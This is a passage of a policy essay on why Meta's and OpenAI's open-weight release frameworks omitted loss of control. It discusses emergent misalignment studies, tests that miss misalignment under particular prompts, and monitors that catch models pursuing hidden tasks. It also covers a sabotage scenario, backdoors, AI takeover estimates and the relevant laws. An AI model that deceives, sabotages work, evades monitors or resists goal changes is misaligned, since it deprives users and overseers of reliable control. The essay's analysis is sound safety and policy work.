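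The EU's AI Act gives developers another, limited reason to release models openly, because it exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. Glimmer could plausibly qualify for the exemption, since it is small and has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Muse Spark Open is less likely to qualify because of its size, its abilities and a licence that restricts some commercial use.

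Meta has refused to sign the Act's code of practice, which requires developers to assess loss of control. The Act still applies to Meta, but the refusal makes its own framework more important as a public statement of how it will assess loss of control before publishing a model.

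## Why misalignment was left out or treated more weakly

The Google DeepMind and xAI frameworks from February 2025 show that open-weight developers could have included misalignment in their release rules that year. Six explanations for the narrower scope at Meta and OpenAI are plausible, and several could be true at once. The companies have stated some of these reasons, and the rest are inferences from what they stood to gain or from the order of events.

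| Explanation | What developers have said | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Models were too weak | OpenAI gave this reason for not fine-tuning gpt-oss for self-improvement | Meta thought the same in February 2025 |
| Publishing weights hardly adds to loss of control | Meta wrote in 2026 that the risk is similar under any deployment | This view shaped the 2025 rules |
| Nobody can certify how a retrained model will behave | Neither Meta nor OpenAI gave this reason in its 2025 documents | The problem discouraged them from setting a threshold |
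| Misuse has a clearer baseline | Meta wanted scenarios it could simulate and decisions based on evidence | The lack of a baseline kept loss of control out |
| Meta had commercial and political interests, or feared concentrated power more | Zuckerberg argues that concentrated power is the greater danger | Either consideration narrowed the criteria |
| The law did not require more | Meta cited legal uncertainty when it refused to sign the EU code | New laws prompted the 2026 revision |

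### Models were too weak

A model is unlikely to escape human control unless it can plan over many steps, hide what it is doing and recover from its mistakes. If no open model could do all three in 2025, a developer could reasonably spend its testing budget on weapons and hacking risks, where even a model that only answers questions might help someone do harm.

The gpt-oss results support this view, since even the copy that OpenAI trained for hacking completed none of the simulated network attacks without help.

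Some people who worry a great deal about loss of control also thought the danger would come from later models. Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* But Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful on balance only once models could speed up algorithmic progress by perhaps 1.5 times, or could replicate and adapt by themselves.

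This explanation is doubtful because Meta wrote its framework for future models. The framework included fully automated attacks on well-defended networks, although six months later even OpenAI's o3 couldn't complete a simulated attack on a much easier network. In the 2026 version, Meta says that its catastrophic outcomes "need not reflect current capabilities of our models". A weak model would have passed a loss-of-control test easily, so adding one would have been little burden to Meta.

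Weakness therefore explains OpenAI skipping one experiment on one model better than it explains Meta leaving a whole risk out of a standing policy. This explanation also doesn't apply to minor misbehaviour, such as inventing test results, which takes little skill.

### Publishing weights hardly adds to loss of control

On one view, the decision to publish a model's weights matters a great deal for misuse and very little for loss of control. A terrorist needs access to a model, and publishing the weights gives everyone access. But a misaligned model could evade oversight on its developer's own servers before anyone had decided whether to publish it.

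Meta takes roughly this position in its 2026 framework. It says that cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes are more likely to come from people using a model adversarially, whereas loss of control may occur "with similar probability with any type of deployment, including internal deployment". Tse and colleagues gave a similar reason for leaving loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks.

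There is a good case for giving misalignment less weight in a release framework, because a misaligned model may be most dangerous on the developer's own research systems. There it could have a lot of computing power, access to training code and a part in building its successor. A copy on someone's desktop computer has none of these unless it can acquire them.

However, Meta's statement is about how likely loss of control is. It doesn't address how much people could do about it afterwards, and publishing the weights changes that considerably.

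Suppose an agent sabotages one job in 10,000, wherever it runs. Over 10 million jobs, it would sabotage about 1,000. A company that hosts the agent and reads its logs might notice the pattern after about ten cases in 100,000 jobs, then withdraw the model. If people run the same jobs on thousands of private machines, most owners will see one case or none, and nobody will add up the cases. Even if a researcher finds the pattern, the developer can't recall the copies.

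The effect on shutdown is more mixed. Anyone who runs a copy can switch it off without asking the developer, which is a real form of control, but no one can switch off all the copies, and some people may not want to switch off theirs.

Open release also creates more opportunities for a model to become misaligned. Casper and colleagues point out that open models are often modified and redistributed several times, sometimes across national borders. Anyone involved can introduce harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when it receives a secret signal. It is then hard to tell who is responsible.

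Even if the probabilities are similar, that only means a model needs the same loss-of-control test before any deployment, open or closed. Meta accepted this in April 2026 when it added loss of control as a risk for all its frontier models. Tse and colleagues left it out of a framework designed for open weights, which makes sense only if the developer has another policy that covers it.

### Nobody can certify how a retrained model will behave

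The results of a developer's propensity tests may not hold after thousands of people retrain the model, so one could argue that a release threshold for honesty is pointless for open weights. Capability is easier to handle, because developers can estimate its upper limit through malicious fine-tuning.

The best support for this argument is research on emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects too. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws.

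They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that proposed AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers.

In one control experiment, the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for a computer security class, and the model trained on those examples did not become broadly misaligned. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, and it seems to matter whether the examples show an assistant harming an unsuspecting user.

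The effect also appears outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments with bad advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each field, the researchers had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions, with separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused significant misalignment, and the subtly wrong ones caused slightly more than the obviously wrong ones. That is worrying because subtle mistakes are harder for a company to find in its training data, although real data would rarely consist entirely of mistakes.

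### How reliably emergent misalignment occurs

Later experiments complicate this picture, particularly for open-weight models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a successful replication on GPT-4o, where training on insecure code worsened results on all six benchmarks. Misaligned behaviour rose by 23.1 percentage points on the deception benchmark, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods) and 13.4 on the researchers' own alignment test.

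The same researchers then trained models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and gpt-oss families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They counted emergent misalignment as consistent only if it was statistically significant with both random seeds, and by that standard it was uncommon. They also cite another team that found no emergent misalignment when it trained Qwen3-32B on insecure code.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) seems to support the opposite view. It reports that alignment scores fell after insecure-code training in all four model families tested, including Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers took 30 answers to each of Betley's eight questions and compared each model with a version trained on secure code.

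The two sets of results may be compatible, because the researchers used different models and a fall in the average score is an easier standard to meet than a significant effect with both seeds. Together, the results suggest that narrow fine-tuning can damage a model's behaviour, but a developer can't assume that it usually will.

A more serious problem is that safety tests may miss the damage. The experiments in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with other data in different proportions. Every version appeared aligned in standard tests. With a system prompt about coding, which resembled the context of the insecure examples, misalignment appeared and grew with the share of insecure code. A business could therefore retrain an open model, repeat the usual safety tests and get a falsely reassuring result.

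### What a developer could still test

Developers can test the version they publish, even though they can't guarantee how every future version will behave. They already test refusals, which fine-tuning can also remove.

A developer that retrains copies of its model on ordinary commercial data to see how their behaviour changes could also include data that contains mistakes. It could then check the copies for deception both in general conversation and in the setting where they will work.

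Some evidence suggests that developers could partly predict how narrow fine-tuning will change a model's alignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations (the internal values a model computes as it processes a prompt) before any narrow fine-tuning. These activations helped predict how well aligned the models' answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. This correlation is far from a guarantee, but developers might use it to choose which behaviours to test most carefully.

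Emergent misalignment also raises a question about Meta's current presumption that a model keeps its risk threshold after "non-material" fine-tuning. This is a reasonable shortcut for capabilities, since a small amount of training is unlikely to make a model that is poor at hacking an expert at it. It is less safe for propensities, because fine-tuning on 6,000 coding examples was enough to change how GPT-4o talked about humanity.

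Behaviour is hard to certify, which is a good reason not to rely on an honesty score alone. But if a developer can't predict how a powerful model will behave after ordinary retraining, it has more reason to be cautious about publishing the model.

### Misuse has a clearer baseline

To measure marginal risk, a developer has to compare the model with a baseline. This is fairly natural for biological weapons, because an uplift study can include a control group that doesn't have the model.

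Researchers can't measure the risk of loss of control by comparison with a control group that lacks the model, because without the model there is nothing to lose control of. They also can't estimate from past cases how often such a catastrophe happens. Meta still called its threat modelling for loss of control "nascent" in 2026, so it plausibly found rules for weapons and hacking easier to write in 2025.

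But developers can make useful comparisons, such as between an open release and a hosted release of the same model, or between a new open model and the previous one. Meta's hidden-task tests of Muse Spark could be a starting point. In those tests, a monitor cut the model's success rate from 36.2% to 8.8%. The 27.4-percentage-point difference roughly measures the protection lost when a user runs such a model without a monitor. It applies only to a model that is trying to hide something, so the developer would also need to estimate how often that happens.

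The baseline for misuse can also change, as it did when new Chinese models came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss.

A developer also doesn't need a marginal comparison for every threshold. Closed developers set limits on deceptive reasoning and automated research without one. The lack of a baseline would have made a misalignment threshold rough, but it doesn't explain why Meta had none.

### Narrow criteria kept Meta free to publish

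Meta had commercial reasons to keep publishing models in early 2025. It earns most of its money from advertising, and Nolan (2025) recounts in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* that Zuckerberg had argued releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue. Meta had much less to lose by giving its models away than a company that charges for access, which would lose customers. Every extra criterion was another possible obstacle to a release.

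Meta also had political reasons for not adopting a misalignment criterion. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg went beyond Meta's earlier appeals to American technological leadership and wrote that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to that leadership, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. A company that believes this will probably be reluctant to adopt a criterion for a danger it can't yet measure.

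Critics see this as part of a pattern. Yank-Jacobs (2026) notes in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Zuckerberg was absent when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for pacing AI development in September 2026.

That month, Zuckerberg (2026) argued in a post on X that labs already have strong incentives to make their models safe, because people don't want misaligned agents and labs face liability for harm. He added that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other companies to do the same.

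These incentives are real but incomplete. Customers will notice an agent that ignores their instructions but may not notice one that deceives them. Liability is also harder to assign once others have modified an open model.

This doesn't prove that commercial or political interests determined the framework's contents. Those interests explain why Meta might want fewer criteria, but not why it kept the ones it did. Biological weapons later became the harder obstacle to Meta's open releases, so a company that wanted only the freedom to publish had good reason to leave them out. Meta might have kept them because governments would have found the omission unacceptable, but this is speculation.

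Meta's later decision to widen the framework also has more than one possible explanation. By then, the company had begun to favour models that it could keep proprietary and charge for, as Griffin and Wagner (2026) describe in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*. Stricter release rules constrain a company less if it plans to publish less. But Meta may equally have widened the framework because its new AI leadership took the risk more seriously.

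### Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power

Zuckerberg may sincerely believe that keeping AI in a few hands is more dangerous than publishing it. His essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026) contains the fullest version of this argument. In it, he calls the balance of power "the foundation of safety".

Zuckerberg argues that because people want different things, no technology can align one AI system with everyone's values, so there can be "no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". He would instead give capable AI to as many people as possible, so that they can compete with and check one another. According to PPC Land, he thinks the most dangerous scenario is leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves.

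This leads Zuckerberg to a different idea of alignment, in which he wants an agent to share its user's goals, not its developer's. He also argues that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, the industry will already have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals, since people wouldn't adopt agents they couldn't trust.

In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, Zuckerberg lists "AI itself" alongside individuals, businesses and governments as a possible holder of concentrated power. He also writes that an AI system directing its own goals is not inherently harmful, as long as the overall balance of power still favours people.

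Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a pause on advanced AI, rejected that assumption. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he asked why Meta thinks it or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". If nobody can control such a system, distributing it more widely doesn't give people more power.

Zuckerberg's argument also depends on different people's AI systems failing in different ways. If ten million people run copies of the same model, a flaw in that model could affect every copy at once. The copies might then be poor checks on one another, even though their owners have conflicting interests. A mixture of models from many developers would fit his argument better than one very popular model.

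Broad access also does not require open weights. Meta could give billions of people a powerful agent through an app, as it has done with its closed Muse models. Open weights prevent Meta from later taking the model away or changing it against users' wishes, which matters if Meta is one of the powerful institutions people should worry about. But Meta would also be unable to withdraw an open-weight model that turned out to be misaligned.

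The essay came four months after Meta added loss of control, so it can't directly explain why Meta had left it out. But Zuckerberg had made a related argument earlier, in his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He separated intentional from unintentional harm and classed fears of self-replicating models as concerns about unintentional harm. He argued that open models should be significantly safer in this respect because many people can examine them. This is the closest Meta came, before the 2025 framework, to giving a reason for worrying less about misalignment in open models, though he didn't present it as a reason to leave the risk out of a release policy.

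Since then Zuckerberg has accepted some limits on openness. In July 2025 he said Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, Nolan reports. With the 2026 essay he promised that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Someone can therefore believe in distributing power and still want a loss-of-control criterion.

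### Open weights as a help to safety research

Another argument is that open weights may reduce the risk of takeover by helping researchers outside the big companies. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

Work on emergent misalignment is another example. Researchers used DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss models to find out how widespread the effect was and when standard tests missed it. However, Betley and colleagues first found the effect in GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Open weights matter most for studying a model's internals, which a fine-tuning service doesn't normally reveal.

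Greenblatt tries to weigh this benefit against deaths from misuse of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt thinks publishing such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than keeping them closed with good safeguards. Most of those deaths come from an increase of somewhat more than 0.1% a year in the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. Greenblatt stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

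Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people in expectation. If open weights reduced this figure by one part in 16,000, they would save 100,000 lives in expectation, enough to offset one year of deaths from misuse. Greenblatt thinks the benefits of outside research and greater public awareness probably outweigh the harm from misuse.

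The conclusion depends almost entirely on these estimates. Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely would see large downsides and hardly any benefit. Greenblatt also accepts that the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Outside researchers probably gain less from the tenth powerful open model than from the first, while each release could still help attackers.

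Greenblatt recommends that people who mainly worry about takeover not campaign against publishing these models, but still press companies to keep their safety commitments and to test honestly for dangerous capabilities. Greenblatt does not recommend publishing the models, and calls doing so without a legitimate outside decision a "unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to take.

This argument is a poor defence of misuse-only rules. A developer that accepts Greenblatt's reasoning needs to know when its models can considerably speed up AI research or replicate on their own, so it should test for those abilities before every major release.

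### The law did not yet require more

When Meta published its first framework in February 2025, no law in force required it to assess loss of control. Three sets of rules have since begun to change that.

| Rules | Loss of control | Open weights | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories must assess it for models with systemic risk | No exemption for these models | Published July 2025; the AI Act's duties began to apply on August 2, 2025 |
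| California's SB 53 | Large developers must address it in a public framework | Same duties as for hosted models | Signed September 2025; in force from January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's rules | Same duties as for hosted models | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The EU code describes loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible causes includes misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the binding AI Act.

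Under the Act, a model counts as having systemic risk by default if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Constantin points out that the exemption for open-source models does not apply above that threshold. Signatories to the code are also supposed to consider how they will release a model and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Most small open models fall below the threshold, and gpt-oss-120b probably did too, which may be why signing the code did not lead OpenAI to test it for loss of control.

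SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model evades the control of its developer or user and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around oversight while the company uses it internally.

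California's SB 53 has no special rule for open weights. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts. Its reference to a model's "user" also makes sense for a downloaded copy, which the developer no longer controls. But the law lets each company choose its own thresholds and doesn't prohibit releasing a model that exceeds them.

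New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state later amended the act to follow California's approach, dropping that ban but keeping a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents.

### Meta's refusal and the timing of its revision

PPC Land reports that Meta declined to sign the EU code in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty. Meta therefore had to show in another way that it had assessed systemic risks. A year later it signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, which does not address loss of control.

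Meta then did not add loss of control to its framework until April 7, 2026, eight months after the EU duties began to apply and just over three months after SB 53 came into force. The delay doesn't necessarily mean that Meta broke any rule, because it launched no successor to Llama 4 in the meantime and the EU gives developers until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. Meta first needed the new framework for Muse Spark, which it launched that same month.

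The wording of the revised framework suggests that California's SB 53 influenced it. Meta's new computing threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as the law's. Meta promises employees a way to report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk, which closely matches the law's whistleblower provisions. It also promises to give authorities summaries of the risks from internal use and to publish a justification when it changes the framework, as the law requires.

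Meta's definition of loss of control looks similar to the EU code's. Its list, "direct, modify, contain, or shut down", differs from the code's mainly by adding containment. These similarities are good evidence that Meta's staff had the new rules in mind, although Meta doesn't give the rules as its reason for adding the risk.

The lack of a legal requirement is a weaker explanation for the original omission. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted rules on autonomy in 2023 and 2024 although no law required them to. The EU's first draft of its code, published in November 2024, already listed loss of control as a systemic risk, nearly three months before Meta published a framework that left it out.

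Legal pressure probably helps explain why Meta had to address loss of control by the spring of 2026, but Meta chose how strict to be. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies the limits Meta set on the MASK and Agentic Misalignment evaluations.
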